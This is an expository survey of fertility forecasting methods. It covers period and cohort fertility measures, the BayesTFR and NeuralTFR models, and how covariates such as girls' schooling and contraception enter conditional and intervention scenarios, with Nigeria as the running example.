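# Conditional scenarios for long-run fertility: adding economic, policy and health covariates to forecasts based on past fertility

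## Fertility measures, baselines and conditional scenarios

A fertility forecast estimates how many children a country's women will have in the years ahead. Demographers can make one from past birth rates alone. A conditional scenario adds a covariate, a measured outside factor such as schooling, contraceptive use, income or family benefits, and estimates how the forecast would change if that factor followed a stated path. For example, a scenario might estimate how many fewer births Nigeria would have if every girl completed lower secondary school by 2030.

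Nigeria had about 206 million people in 2020, and universal secondary schooling by 2030 is one of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, so governments have some reason to ask how many fewer babies would be born there if every girl finished secondary school. Liu (2023), in *Statistical Methods for the Analysis and Prediction of Hierarchical Time Series Data*, built a model that comes close to answering this question. An answer requires a baseline forecast from fertility histories alone, two future paths for girls' schooling, a link between schooling and fertility, and a way to convert the births per woman that fertility models produce into a number of babies. Schooling in Nigeria will probably spread anyway, so the fair comparison is between the expected spread and a faster one. The answer is the scenario difference, which is the number of babies in the reference scenario, where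 schooling takes its expected path, minus the number in the scenario where every girl finishes.

### Births in a year and births in a lifetime

The usual output of these models is the total fertility rate (TFR), the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her reproductive years at one period's age-specific birth rates. To compute it, take the births per woman at each age from 15 to 49 in a single year and add them up. If f(a, t) is the birth rate at age a in year t, then

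TFR(t) = Σ f(a, t)

where the sum runs over ages a. Nobody actually lives that way. A woman who is 20 this year will turn 40 in twenty years' time, when the rate for 40-year-olds may be quite different. But the TFR is available quickly. Nigeria's 2024 Demographic and Health Survey put it at 4.8, down from 5.3 in 2018, according to the newspaper Vanguard, in *Nigeria’s total fertility rate drops to 4.8 per woman in five years*.

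Completed cohort fertility follows real women instead. It is the average number of children actually born to women of one birth cohort by the end of their reproductive years. For women born in year b,

C(b) = Σ f(a, b + a)

so the sum runs along their lives and not across a single year. The price is the wait. The series in Our World in Data's *Completed cohort fertility rate* (2025) ends with women born in 1974. For younger cohorts the UK's Office for National Statistics, ONS (2026), fills in the missing years with projected data. Gonnella, Kantorova and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from Wpp 2024*, go as far as women born in 2055, for whom every number is a forecast.

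The two measures diverge when women change the timing of their births. *Tempo Effects* (2017), a set of university course notes, illustrates this with a made-up example in which women have children in three age groups and each row is a ten-year period.

| Period | Births at 15–24 | Births at 25–34 | Births at 35–44 | TFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Period 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
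| Period 3 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Period 4 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Period 5 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Each cohort runs diagonally down and to the right from the 15–24 column, and each has three children per woman in total. Women who start in period 1 have 0.8 children, then 1.6, then 0.6. Those who start in period 2 postpone some births and have 0.6, 1.7 and 0.7, and those who start in period 3 wait longer still and have 0.4, 1.8 and 0.8. The TFR nevertheless falls to 2.7 in period 3 before it recovers, because the youngest women are then postponing births, while the oldest had their children early and have no postponed births to catch up on.

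Bongaarts and Sobotka, in *Demographic explanation for the recent rise in European fertility*, use a formula for the size of the dip:

TFR = (1 − r) × TFR*

Here r is the number of years by which the mean age at childbearing rises per calendar year, and TFR* is what the TFR would have been if that age had not changed. If the mean age rises by a tenth of a year every year, the TFR is 10% lower than TFR*. The gap depends on how fast the mean age rises, not on how old mothers are. In their simulation, the share of women who ever have a first child stays at 90%, but the mean age at first birth rises from 25 to 30 over fifty years. The TFR for first births drops from 0.9 to 0.62 when the shift is fastest (r = 0.31), then returns to 0.9 as the shift tails off.

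They think much the same happened in Europe, where the average TFR rose from 1.37 in 1999 to 1.56 in 2008. Their preferred timing-adjusted rate barely changed in the eight countries for which they had data. But such adjustments assume that women of all ages delay births by the same amount, and *Tempo Effects* calls it "a tall order" to distinguish delay from smaller families while women are still deciding how many children to have. Sometimes families do get smaller. *Understanding Latin America's Fertility Decline* (Onofri, Berniell and colleagues, 2026) compared women born in the mid-1950s with women born in the mid-1970s and found a substantial drop in completed fertility, mostly because mothers had fewer children, not because more women had none.

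This matters for the Nigerian question because a girl who stays in school longer may simply have her first child later. Part of any fall in the TFR could then come from delayed births, and that part would fade once the age at first birth stopped rising. Family policy can also affect timing. Bongaarts and Sobotka note that around 1991 an extension of parental leave in Sweden changed how parents spaced their children, and the TFR jumped.

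### The three phases of the fertility transition

Demographers call the long move from large families to small ones the fertility transition and split it into three phases. In Phase I, fertility is high and has not begun its lasting decline. In Phase II, it falls. In Phase III, it is low, and its later course is an open question.

Phase I hardly matters for forecasting any more, since all or almost all countries have left it. There is plenty of data on Phase II, which Nigeria is in now. Liu estimated how schooling and contraception are associated with falling fertility using 1,007 observations, each covering one country over five years. They came from 114 countries where the decline was under way and the TFR was still above 2.5.

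Phase III is the least known of the three phases. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* that few countries have been in it, and not for long. The record so far also shows little consistent pattern. Of the 55 countries and territories they counted with a TFR below 1.5 by 2006, 40 later had an apparent recovery, with fertility rising by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those 40 have since dropped back below 1.5.

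The United Nations dates the end of Phase II by two successive rises in the TFR after it has fallen below two children per woman, so under this rule a country whose TFR falls to 1.3 and keeps falling has not entered Phase III. BayesTFR, the Bayesian hierarchical model behind the UN projections, was first estimated for Phase III using only 21 countries, 19 of them European, all of which had seen fertility rise after the transition. If Bongaarts and Sobotka are right, much of the European rise reflected only a slowdown in the postponement of births.

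The gap in knowledge affects even a scenario for a high-fertility country if it runs long enough. Liu uses the same Phase III model in every scenario, so the projected TFRs for Nigeria converge after mid-century whatever happens to schooling in 2030. According to *Long-term population projections* (2024), any stable size of the world population depends on when fertility begins to rise back towards replacement, the level of roughly 2.1 children per woman at which a generation replaces itself.

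### From births per woman to babies

A TFR is not yet a number of births. Demographers get from one to the other with the cohort-component method, which starts from a count of the population by age and sex and moves it forward step by step. Over one year, some people at each age die and the rest grow a year older; migrants arrive and leave. The women of each age have births at that age's rate, so that

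births(t) = Σ W(a, t) × f(a, t)

where W(a, t) is the number of women aged a. The newborns, divided into girls and boys, enter at the bottom, and the next step begins. With a million women aged 25 and a birth rate of 0.20 at that age, there are 200,000 births; at a rate of 0.19 there are 10,000 fewer. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) does this for 237 countries and areas, in single-year steps from 1 January 1950 to the end of this century.

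The forecaster needs an age pattern as well as a TFR, because the same TFR can produce different numbers of births depending on how many women are at the ages when fertility is highest. A change in fertility also affects births a generation later, since girls who are not born in the 2030s cannot become mothers in the 2050s. Scenarios whose TFRs have converged can therefore still differ in population decades later.

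Liu projects that if every girl in Nigeria completes lower secondary school by 2030, the median TFR would be 0.18 lower in 2030–2035 and the population about 3.9 million smaller in 2035. If death and migration rates are the same in both scenarios, the difference in births is somewhat more than 3.9 million, because some of those children would have died young. The uncertainty around either projection is far wider than the difference between them. By comparison, the survey estimate of Nigeria's TFR fell by half a child between 2018 and 2024, well before schooling was universal.

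### "If we observe this" and "if we bring this about"

An unconditional forecast estimates the likely future of fertility without assuming a particular path for covariates such as schooling and income. It either averages over their possible paths or uses the past trend in fertility as a proxy for them. A forecast that includes covariates is still unconditional if the model takes their future values from forecasts of those covariates.

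A conditional forecast has the form "if we observe this path". Someone learns, or supposes, that schooling went a certain way, and revises the fertility forecast to match. An intervention scenario has the form "if we bring this path about". Write H for past fertility, F for future fertility and X for schooling, and the three statements are

- unconditional forecast: P(F | H)
- conditional forecast: P(F | H, X = x)
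- intervention scenario: P(F | H, do(X = x))

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for somebody setting X to x, as opposed to finding it there.

A conditional forecast of fertility can differ from the effect of a policy that changes the same covariate. In a country where girls' schooling has risen sharply, incomes were probably rising as well, and clinics may have been opening. A forecaster who sees only the schooling figures is right to lower the fertility forecast to account for these likely changes too, but a ministry that builds schools would get only the effect of the schools themselves.

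Liu presents both conditional forecasts and intervention scenarios. To check the model, Liu withheld the data for 2015–2020, re-estimated the model, and projected fertility using the actual values of schooling, contraceptive use and GDP for those years. This is a conditional forecast, and it could be accurate even if schooling had no effect on fertility. The projections for meeting the UN goals are intervention scenarios. Liu treats their purpose as causal from the start and states the assumptions they need, which a good forecasting record alone cannot justify.

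### Two meanings of "exogenous"

Scenario builders often describe their covariates as exogenous, which can mean two different things. The first is that the covariate's path came from outside the fertility model. The second, a much stronger claim, is that the covariate is causally independent of fertility, so that fertility does not affect it and no hidden factor drives both.

Liu takes projections of GDP per capita from a separate model, so GDP is exogenous in the bookkeeping sense. But lower fertility may itself raise incomes, because there are fewer dependants for each worker and more women can take paid jobs. Liu acknowledges this possible reverse effect but leaves it out of the causal diagram, arguing that including it would not change what a causal reading of schooling and contraception requires. Fertility may also affect schooling, since a teenager who has a baby may leave school, and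 parents with two children can often keep them in school longer than parents with six can.

*Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, from the Global Burden of Disease Study, bases its alternative scenarios on "independent drivers": education, contraception and policies to encourage births. However, the pro-natal policies start only once the TFR falls to 1.75, so this driver depends on fertility by construction. This is a sensible way to write a scenario, because governments do respond to low fertility in this way. It also means that anyone who simply compared countries with and without such policies would find the policies where fertility was lowest.

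### Why condition at all

Greater accuracy is not the reason to add covariates to fertility forecasts. Liu aimed only to predict about as well as BayesTFR while allowing for policy. Ciganda and colleagues match BayesTFR's accuracy fifteen years ahead with an endogenous model, a neural network that uses only past fertility. Such a model already carries some information about schooling and contraception, because both were spreading while fertility fell, but it cannot separate their contributions.

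Planners need that separation. An education minister can't set the TFR but can build schools, and a finance minister in a low-fertility country can raise child benefit. The UN's high and low variants don't help them much. They add or subtract half a child from the medium TFR, which shows how a different fertility rate would change the population but not what might produce that rate. A baseline has the same limitation. It has no term for schooling, so its forecast for Nigeria is the same whether or not the schools open.

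## Building a baseline from fertility histories alone

A baseline is a rule that turns a country's past TFRs into a forecast, with a range for how far off it may be. The rule can be as simple as a straight line. More complex baselines let the pace of decline depend on how high fertility is, and must include an assumption about what happens once it is low.

### Drift

Drift extends the recent trend. A forecaster takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of the TFR over the last few years, calls it m, and assumes that it will continue:

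log TFR(t + h) = log TFR(t) + h × m

where h is the number of years ahead. Working in logarithms turns the trend into a constant percentage change and keeps the forecast above zero. Nigeria's survey figures, 5.3 in 2018 and 4.8 in 2024, imply a fall of about 1.6% a year. Fifteen more years at that rate would bring the TFR to about 3.7.

Ciganda and colleagues use drift as a benchmark. They measure each country's trend over five to ten years, choosing the length that would have forecast best in the past. To set the prediction intervals, they make forecasts from earlier dates, pool the errors across all countries at each horizon, and use the spread of those errors.

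A drift forecast ignores where a country is in the fertility transition. If the decline has only just begun, the forecast shows fertility continuing to fall slowly, although declines usually speed up. For a country at 1.3 children per woman where fertility is falling by 2% a year, the forecast is about 0.5 after 50 years.

### The decline in BayesTFR

In BayesTFR the pace of decline depends on the level of fertility. Alkema, Raftery and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Projections of the Total Fertility Rate for All Countries*, start from a regularity that the UN's demographers already relied on: fertility falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as families become small. For a country in Phase II they write

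TFR(t + 1) = TFR(t) − g(TFR(t)) + ε(t)

where t counts five-year periods, g is the expected fall and ε is a random error. The expected fall is the difference between two S-shaped logistic curves, hence the name "double logistic". With L(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and T for the current TFR,

g(T) = d × { L[4.39 × (T − Δ4 − Δ3/2) / Δ3] − L[4.39 × (T − U + Δ1/2) / Δ1] }

The curve containing Δ3 slows the decline when fertility gets low, and the curve containing Δ1 holds it back at the start. Each country has its own d, which is the ceiling on the fall in any five years, and its own Δ1 to Δ4, which divide the fertility scale into stretches. The four stretches add up to U, the TFR at which the decline begins. As fertility drops from U to U − Δ1, the pace rises from about a tenth of d to more than eight tenths. It stays between 0.8d and d across the stretch Δ2 and slackens across Δ3, and by the time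 the TFR has reached Δ4 it is back to a tenth of d. (The constant 4.39 is 2 ln 9, which makes each logistic curve climb from 0.1 to 0.9 over its own stretch.)

Here is the curve for a made-up country with d = 0.8, Δ1 = 1, Δ2 = 1.5, Δ3 = 2.5 and Δ4 = 1.5, so that U = 6.5.

| Current TFR | Expected fall over the next five years |
|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.08 |
| 5.5 | 0.71 |
| 4.8 | 0.77 |
| 4.0 | 0.72 |
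| 2.75 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 |

The speed of fertility decline varies widely between countries. Alkema and colleagues put the fastest five-year fall at around one child per woman in Thailand and around 0.4 in India.

The error ε has a normal distribution centred on zero. Its spread is greatest at a TFR of about 4 or 5, shrinks at higher and lower TFRs, and is larger for the years before 1975. The first period of a country's decline has its own error distribution, which allows the decline to start suddenly.

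Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery (2022), in *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate*, adapted the model to single years. (This is Peiran Liu; Daphne Liu produced the Nigerian schooling scenario.) In yearly data, each year's error is correlated with the next. The correlation is about 0.7 for some major countries, so if fertility there falls by 0.05 more than expected this year, it will probably fall by about 0.035 more than expected next year. The annual version therefore carries part of each error forward. Surveys and censuses often disagree about a country's past TFR, so the updated model can also estimate the bias and error of each type of source. Its forecasts then start from a range of values instead of a single figure.

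### Borrowing from other countries

Five parameters are a lot to estimate from one country's record. Alkema and colleagues had at most eleven five-year falls for any country, and often fewer. They therefore assume that each country's parameters come from a world distribution, whose centre and spread they estimate from all countries together. For the maximum fall, the assumption is

log[(d − 0.25) / (2.5 − d)] ~ Normal(χ, ψ²)

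where χ and ψ² are the world mean and variance on the transformed scale. The transformation keeps d between 0.25 and 2.5 children per five years; the fastest fall on record, in China, was about 2. The other parameters have world distributions too.

A country's estimate is then roughly a weighted average of its own history and the world pattern, and a longer history gets more weight. Mozambique's decline had only recently begun, so the 95% interval for its fastest five-year fall ran from about 0.3 to 0.8 children per woman, which covers both a slow transition and a fast one.

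To make a forecast, the software draws a set of parameters and a sequence of errors, runs the country's TFR forward, and repeats this many times. The median of the simulated paths is the central forecast, and the 10th and 90th percentiles bound the 80% prediction interval. A planner can also use these national paths to build a baseline for a state or province. Ševčíková, Raftery and Gerland (2018), in *Probabilistic projection of subnational total fertility rates*, tried several methods on data from 47 countries and got the best results by multiplying each national path by a regional factor that changes slowly.

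### How recovery enters BayesTFR

In Phase III the model pulls fertility towards a long-run mean μ:

TFR(t + 1) = μ + ρ × (TFR(t) − μ) + error

This is a first-order autoregression. If ρ lies between 0 and 1, the gap between the TFR and μ is expected to shrink by a fraction 1 − ρ in each period. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, describe a version with μ fixed at 2.1 for every country. They estimated ρ at 0.89 and the standard deviation of the error at 0.10. For a country with a TFR of 1.5, the expected value five years later is

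2.1 + 0.89 × (1.5 − 2.1) = 1.57

with an 80% interval of about 1.44 to 1.69. Ten such steps, or fifty years, bring the expected TFR to 1.91. Recovery is slow, but nothing in the equation can stop it except bad luck in the errors.

The evidence for a mean of 2.1 was thin. When Alkema and colleagues wrote, the United States was the only country whose fertility had returned to replacement level after falling below it, and it has since fallen again. Basten, Coleman and Gu objected in 2012 that a rule drawn mostly from Europe need not hold in South Korea, Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan. Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept the criticism, but they showed that the model could accommodate it by giving each country its own μ and ρ, drawn from world distributions, and capping the world average of μ at 2.1. The projections hardly changed for most of the 21 Phase III countries, but Singapore's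 levelled off at 1.5 instead of 2.1.

The choice of mean matters a good deal for a country with a fertility rate of 1.2, for example. With ρ at 0.89, a mean of 2.1 implies a rise of 0.10 in the first five years, compared with only 0.03 for a mean of 1.5. BayesTFR now uses country-specific means by default.

A country mean still leaves a selection problem. Countries enter the Phase III data only after two successive rises in fertility, and Singapore was the only one of the five Asian economies that had qualified. The other four, where fertility had not recovered, contributed nothing to the estimates of post-transition fertility, yet their forecasts soon depend on those estimates. In Alkema and colleagues' projections, a simulated path enters Phase III once it has fallen to Δ4 or below and then rises in a single period. At very low fertility the expected fall is close to zero (the model sets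 it to exactly zero below a TFR of 1), so random error alone pushes about half of the paths upwards in the next period, and those paths then follow the autoregressive model.

### Loosening the shape of the decline

The double logistic curve is an assumption too, and some countries fit it badly. Zambia's decline, for example, has sped up in recent years, and its fitted curve does not capture this. *Flexible modeling of demographic transition processes with a Bayesian hierarchical B-splines model* (Susmann and Alkema, 2024) keeps the phases and the world distributions but replaces the Phase II curve with a B-spline. A B-spline is a smooth curve built from short polynomial pieces, and here its shape comes largely from the data.

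They tested it by withholding recent data. When they used only data from before 2003, their preferred version had a median absolute error of 0.21 births per woman, against 0.25 for BayesTFR. In Africa the figures were 0.29 and 0.36. BayesTFR had forecast a faster fall in African fertility than occurred. The median country ended up 0.31 births per woman above its forecast, and 19% of countries ended up above the 80% interval, where 10% would be normal. When the forecasts were shorter, BayesTFR did slightly better with a 2008 cutoff (0.11 against 0.12) and clearly better with a 2013 cutoff (0.035 against 0.054). The extra flexibility improved accuracy only over the longest horizon, and it came with wider prediction intervals.

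### NeuralTFR

NeuralTFR, a model by Ciganda and colleagues, learns how fertility changes without using phases or long-run means. It learns from 55,194 TFR estimates for 230 countries and territories between 1950 and 2025. Nearly all come from the UN's compilation of survey, census and register estimates. Ciganda and colleagues avoided the finished series in *World Population Prospects* because it already contains modelling assumptions about the past.

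The network trains on overlapping twelve-year windows from all countries' histories together. For each year in a window, it receives the logarithm of the TFR and its change since the year before, but no country names or covariates. It then predicts the next fifteen years.

NeuralTFR is a small neural network that uses gated recurrent units, which process a sequence one step at a time and update a running summary, in this case 16 numbers. One layer processes the twelve years of history. A second layer starts from the resulting summary and forecasts one year at a time, using each year's median forecast as an input for the next.

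For every future year the network produces five quantiles: the median and the limits of the 80% and 95% prediction intervals. It learns them by minimising quantile loss. If q is the forecast for quantile τ and y is the outcome, the loss is

τ × (y − q) when y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) when y is below it.

For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.09 when the outcome is 0.1 above the forecast, but only 0.01 when it is 0.1 below. The forecast with the lowest total penalty over many cases is therefore one that about nine in ten outcomes fall below. Ciganda and colleagues train the network ten times from different random starting points and take the median of the ten forecasts for each quantile, so that no single run has much influence.

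### A regression that does nearly as well

To find out what the network had learned, Ciganda and colleagues fed it 28 invented histories, which combined seven final levels of fertility with four steady trends. Whatever the trend, it forecast a rise over fifteen years when the history ended at 1.2 or below, and a fall when it ended at 1.6 or above. They also replaced each real history with a flat line at its last value, which raised the network's loss by about 10% for the first two forecast years but hardly at all by the fifteenth. The longer-run forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the current level of fertility.

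This relationship is simple enough to model without a neural network. Ciganda and colleagues wrote it as a spline regression that predicts future fertility from the current level and the last three yearly changes. The effect of each predictor is a line made of connected straight segments, so the slope for current fertility can be different at 1.3 than at 4. All countries share the same coefficients. Susmann and Alkema's spline, by contrast, covers only the transition and gives each country its own curve.

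Few countries have been at very low fertility for long, so separate estimates for each distant forecast year were unstable. Ciganda and colleagues added a penalty that makes the regression coefficients change smoothly from one forecast year to the next. For populations starting with fertility below 1.5, the penalty raised the share of outcomes that fell within the 80% intervals in years 11 to 15 from 62% to 80%.

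### The fifteen-year test

Ciganda and colleagues compared the models on 144 populations, with forecasts starting in 1995, 2000 and 2006. They re-estimated every model, including the annual version of BayesTFR, at each starting date using only data up to that year. Their main measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides the size of each error by the average of the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 1.6 when the outcome is 1.5 gives an error of 6.5%. They averaged the errors for each population over the fifteen years and the three starting dates, then took the median across populations.

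| Model | Median sMAPE |
|---|---|
| Spline regression | 8.30% |
| NeuralTFR | 8.37% |
| BayesTFR | 8.96% |
| Linear regression | 9.71% |
| Drift | 12.60% |

The linear regression uses the same predictors as the spline but has only one slope for each. It still learns across countries, which accounts for most of the improvement over drift. Letting the slopes vary with the level of fertility improves the forecasts further. The network's central forecast is no more accurate than the spline's, though its 95% intervals are slightly better.

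NeuralTFR's lead over BayesTFR is small. It had the lower error in 52% of populations, and the typical difference of 0.48 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 1.07. The spline's advantage is a little clearer, at 0.60 points with an interval from 0.14 to 1.06. However, Ciganda and colleagues designed the spline after seeing how the network performed on the same forecasts. The intervals also treat the 144 populations as independent, although fertility in neighbouring countries often rises and falls together.

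Forecast errors differ more between groups of countries than the averages show. Among populations that started below 1.5 births per woman, NeuralTFR's error was 1.76 points, or about a fifth, lower than BayesTFR's, and BayesTFR's forecasts were too high by an average of 0.08 births per woman. Among those that started at or above replacement level, forecasts from all three leading models were too low, by 0.09 births per woman for BayesTFR and 0.11 for the other two. Susmann and Alkema's results for Africa are consistent with this, so a baseline for a country like Nigeria may well be too low even before anyone adds a schooling scenario.

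### Where recovery gives way to decline

The models disagree most about countries with a TFR of around 1.5 to 1.7. On average, populations that started below about 1.5 had higher fertility fifteen years later, and those that started above it had lower fertility. The starting TFR at which forecasts changed from a rise to a fall was 1.42 in NeuralTFR, 1.53 in the spline regression and 1.66 in BayesTFR. BayesTFR therefore tends to forecast a slight recovery for a country at 1.6, although fertility fell on average from that level. Among populations that started between 1.5 and 2.1, about 20% of outcomes fell below BayesTFR's 80% intervals, twice the expected share. The linear regression forecast a decline at every level, even below 1.5, where fertility rose on average, because its single slope cannot turn upwards at low fertility.

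The observed turning point of 1.5 may be too favourable to recovery, since most recoveries from very low fertility did not last. Several peaked in 2015 or 2021, just as the forecast periods that began in 2000 and 2006 ended, so the test measured them near their highest point.

All three leading models wrongly predicted that fertility would rise in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, the only populations with fertility below 1.2 in 2006. It fell instead, in South Korea to less than one birth per woman. Up to then, only two populations in the data had ever been below 1.0, and most of the experience of very low fertility came from Europe, where birth rates had picked up after 2000. Ciganda and colleagues point to marriage as the difference. In the four Asian populations, people married later or not at all, and, unlike in much of Europe, births outside marriage did not make up for it. A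 model that uses only fertility data cannot distinguish between these two settings when both have a TFR of 1.2.

Some forecasts at low fertility were too low rather than too high. Romania's fertility recovered by more than NeuralTFR and the spline forecast, and BayesTFR came closer. In Kazakhstan, where fertility was already rising in 2006, every model except drift forecast a decline.

### What a baseline already contains

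None of these models has a term for schooling, income or contraception, but the forecasts still include the past effects of all three. For example, the expected fall at a TFR of 4 is an average over countries that passed through that level, so it includes whatever their usual progress in schooling contributed.

Suppose that a rise of ΔS in the share of women with lower secondary schooling lowers fertility by b × ΔS over five years. The baseline already contains b times the usual rise. A scenario with a different rise should therefore change the forecast only by

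b × (ΔS − usual ΔS)

Anyone who subtracts the whole of b × ΔS counts the usual part twice.

Liu and Raftery (2020), in *How Do Education and Family Planning Accelerate Fertility Decline?*, help show how much the baseline contains. They studied 666 five-year falls in fertility in 121 countries where the transition was under way and the TFR was above 2.5. They ran the same regression with and without the fall predicted by BayesTFR's double logistic curve. Each covariate is a change over the five years, and both versions include economic growth and an indicator for sub-Saharan Africa.

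| Covariate | Coefficient without the expected fall | Coefficient with the expected fall |
|---|---|---|
| Women with lower secondary schooling or more | 1.87 | 1.52 |
| Use of modern contraception | 3.87 | 2.67 |
| Decline in child mortality | 3.03 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Urbanisation | 1.10 | −0.35 (not significant) |

Adding the expected fall to the regression reduces the coefficient for schooling by about a fifth and the one for contraception by almost a third. The covariates without the expected fall explain 29% of the variation in how fast fertility fell. The expected fall and the regional indicator together explain 45%, and all the variables together explain 55%. These figures measure fit to past data, not forecast accuracy, but they suggest that a country's fertility history contains more information about its next five years than the covariates do.

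The median five-year rise in the share of women with lower secondary schooling was 4.5 percentage points. If that is the usual rise and a scenario assumes 10 points, the TFR should fall by an extra 1.52 × 0.055, or 0.08. Using the full 10 points would give 0.15. The coefficient b also has to come from a regression that includes the baseline, because the estimate of 1.87 partly measures the general course of the transition, which the forecast already includes.

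The rise in schooling that counts as usual depends on the baseline. BayesTFR fits a separate curve to each country, so if a government built schools quickly for twenty years and fertility fell quickly as a result, that country's curve will be steep. The forecast then in effect assumes that something will keep fertility falling at that pace, even if the government has stopped building schools. NeuralTFR and the spline regression share one set of coefficients across all countries, so their usual rise is closer to an international average for countries at that level of fertility.

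The coefficients for child mortality and urbanisation lose their significance when the expected fall in fertility is added to the regression. Falling child mortality may still have affected births. Past fertility may already reflect that effect, in which case the covariate adds little to the forecast. A planner therefore cannot use a near-zero coefficient from this regression to work out what would happen if child mortality fell faster than usual.

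Low-fertility baselines may also already include some effects of family policy. BayesTFR's original estimate of recovery used data from several countries, including Sweden, where an extension of parental leave changed the timing of births around 1991. If policies like this caused some of the recovery in the data, a forecaster who adds the full effect of a new benefit to BayesTFR's projected rise may be counting part of that effect twice.

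## Choosing covariates and projecting their future paths

Many things rise or fall along with fertility, but few of them add much to a good baseline. Ciganda and colleagues forecast well from past fertility alone, so an outside factor has to earn its place. A covariate is worth adding if it passes four tests:

- There is a plausible mechanism by which it could change the number of births.
- Data on it are comparable across countries and go back several decades.
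- It helps to explain changes in fertility that past fertility does not.
- Its future path is easier to forecast than fertility itself.

The last test, whether the covariate can itself be forecast, is easy to forget. Unemployment may well affect births, but if nobody can forecast it ten years ahead, a fertility model that depends on it only replaces one unknown with another. The test is less strict when a planner sets the covariate's path, for example by promising to put every girl through school. Even then, the reference scenario needs a forecast of what would happen without that policy.

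The table below applies the tests to seven common candidate covariates. The column on past fertility is based on Liu and Raftery's regressions for high-fertility countries. The other entries are rough judgements.

| Covariate | Mechanism | Data | Adds to past fertility? | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's schooling | Better job prospects make time spent on children more costly | Good, but in five-year steps | Yes | Fairly predictable, since many future mothers are already at school |
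| Modern contraceptive use | Women can avoid births they do not want | Fair; the long series covers only married or cohabiting women | Yes, more than any other | Moderately predictable |
| Child mortality | Parents need fewer births to reach the family size they want | Good | No | Fairly predictable outside wars and epidemics |
| Income | Children become more affordable, but parents' time costs more | Good | A little, with no clear direction | Hard to predict |
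| Urbanisation | Housing costs more and children do less farm work | Good, though definitions of "urban" differ | No | Fairly predictable |
| Unemployment | Couples with insecure incomes postpone births | Good in rich countries, poor where most work is informal | Not tested | Hard to predict beyond a year or two |
| Family spending | Benefits and childcare lower the cost of children | Mostly from rich countries | Not tested | Depends on political decisions, so easier to assume than to forecast |

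Each extra covariate also reduces the usable data. The UN's estimates of contraceptive use begin in 1970 and cover 197 countries, but when *Educational boundaries explain strength and variation in global fertility convergence* added them to a model of national fertility trends, only 134 countries and about 700 observations remained. Data can also be missing within a single country. *The short- and long-term determinants of fertility in Uruguay* (2023) uses GDP per capita, female employment, school enrolment and infant mortality, and the years with data vary considerably between series.

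A mechanism that affects fertility in one region may not do so in another. *Human fertility in relation to education, economy, religion, contraception, and family planning* (Götmark and Andersson, 2020) compares 141 countries in six regions. In five regions, fertility was lower where women had more years of schooling. In the sixth, which consists of Western Europe and a few related countries such as the United States and Australia, it was higher. A schooling coefficient estimated in high-fertility countries therefore has no obvious use in a forecast for France. The comparison also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of covariates by comparing their levels across countries, because countries with more schooling also tend to be richer and less religious.

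### Which covariates add to past fertility

Liu and Raftery worked with five-year changes instead of levels. Their regression has the form

fall in TFR = β₀ + β₁ × expected fall + β₂ × rise in schooling + β₃ × rise in contraceptive use + other covariates + error

where the expected fall is again BayesTFR's. They allowed the errors of countries in the same UN region and period to be correlated, and estimated the correlation at about 0.25.

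They added the covariates one at a time, starting with those furthest removed from births and ending with contraception, and did this both with and without the expected fall. The table gives each covariate's coefficient at the step where they first added it.

| Covariate, in order of entry | Without the expected fall | With the expected fall |
|---|---|---|
| Urbanisation | 2.00 | −0.01 (not significant) |
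| Economic growth | −0.52 (not significant) | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Change in economic growth | 0.40 (not significant) | 0.38 |
| Women with lower secondary schooling or more | 2.45 | 1.98 |
| Decline in child mortality | 4.94 | 0.81 (not significant) |
| Use of modern contraception | 3.87 | 2.67 |

Including the expected fall removes most of the coefficient for child mortality but much less of those for schooling and contraception, as in the full regression shown earlier. The coefficients for schooling and child mortality are larger here than in that regression because contraception, which accounts for part of their association with fertility, is added only at the last step. With the expected fall included, schooling adds three percentage points to the share of variation explained, child mortality adds nothing and contraception adds seven.

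The result for child mortality is surprising because countries with high child mortality tend to have high fertility. The correlation between the two levels is 0.77, but the correlation between their five-year changes is only 0.10. When child mortality fell quickly in a country, fertility usually did not fall unusually fast in the same five years. Parents may take longer than that to respond to lower child mortality.

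Income is harder to interpret. In the full regression, faster economic growth is associated with a slower fall in fertility, while an acceleration in growth is associated with a faster fall. The two measures overlap, and Liu and Raftery don't offer a simple interpretation of either coefficient.

The regression is probably a harder test of the covariates than a real forecast would be. BayesTFR fits each country's curve to its whole record, so the expected fall for, say, 1985–1990 draws on data from that period and later. A forecaster in 1985 would have had a worse baseline and might have gained more from the covariates.

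### Granger causality

Liu and Raftery took the idea for this comparison from Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. Schooling "Granger-causes" fertility if past schooling improves a forecast that already uses past fertility. In terms of the variance of the forecast error,

Var(error using past fertility and past schooling) < Var(error using past fertility alone)

Liu and Raftery compare the fall in fertility over five years with the rise in schooling over the same five years, whereas a strict test would use only schooling data from before the forecast period. Their comparison shows how much it would help a scenario builder to know the path of schooling, but it cannot establish that schooling changed first. It is still fairly safe to assume that it did, because the measure covers women aged 20–39, most of whom left lower secondary school years earlier. The same assumption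 is less safe for contraception. A woman who decides to have no more children may start using it at once, so contraceptive use and fertility can change together because her wishes changed.

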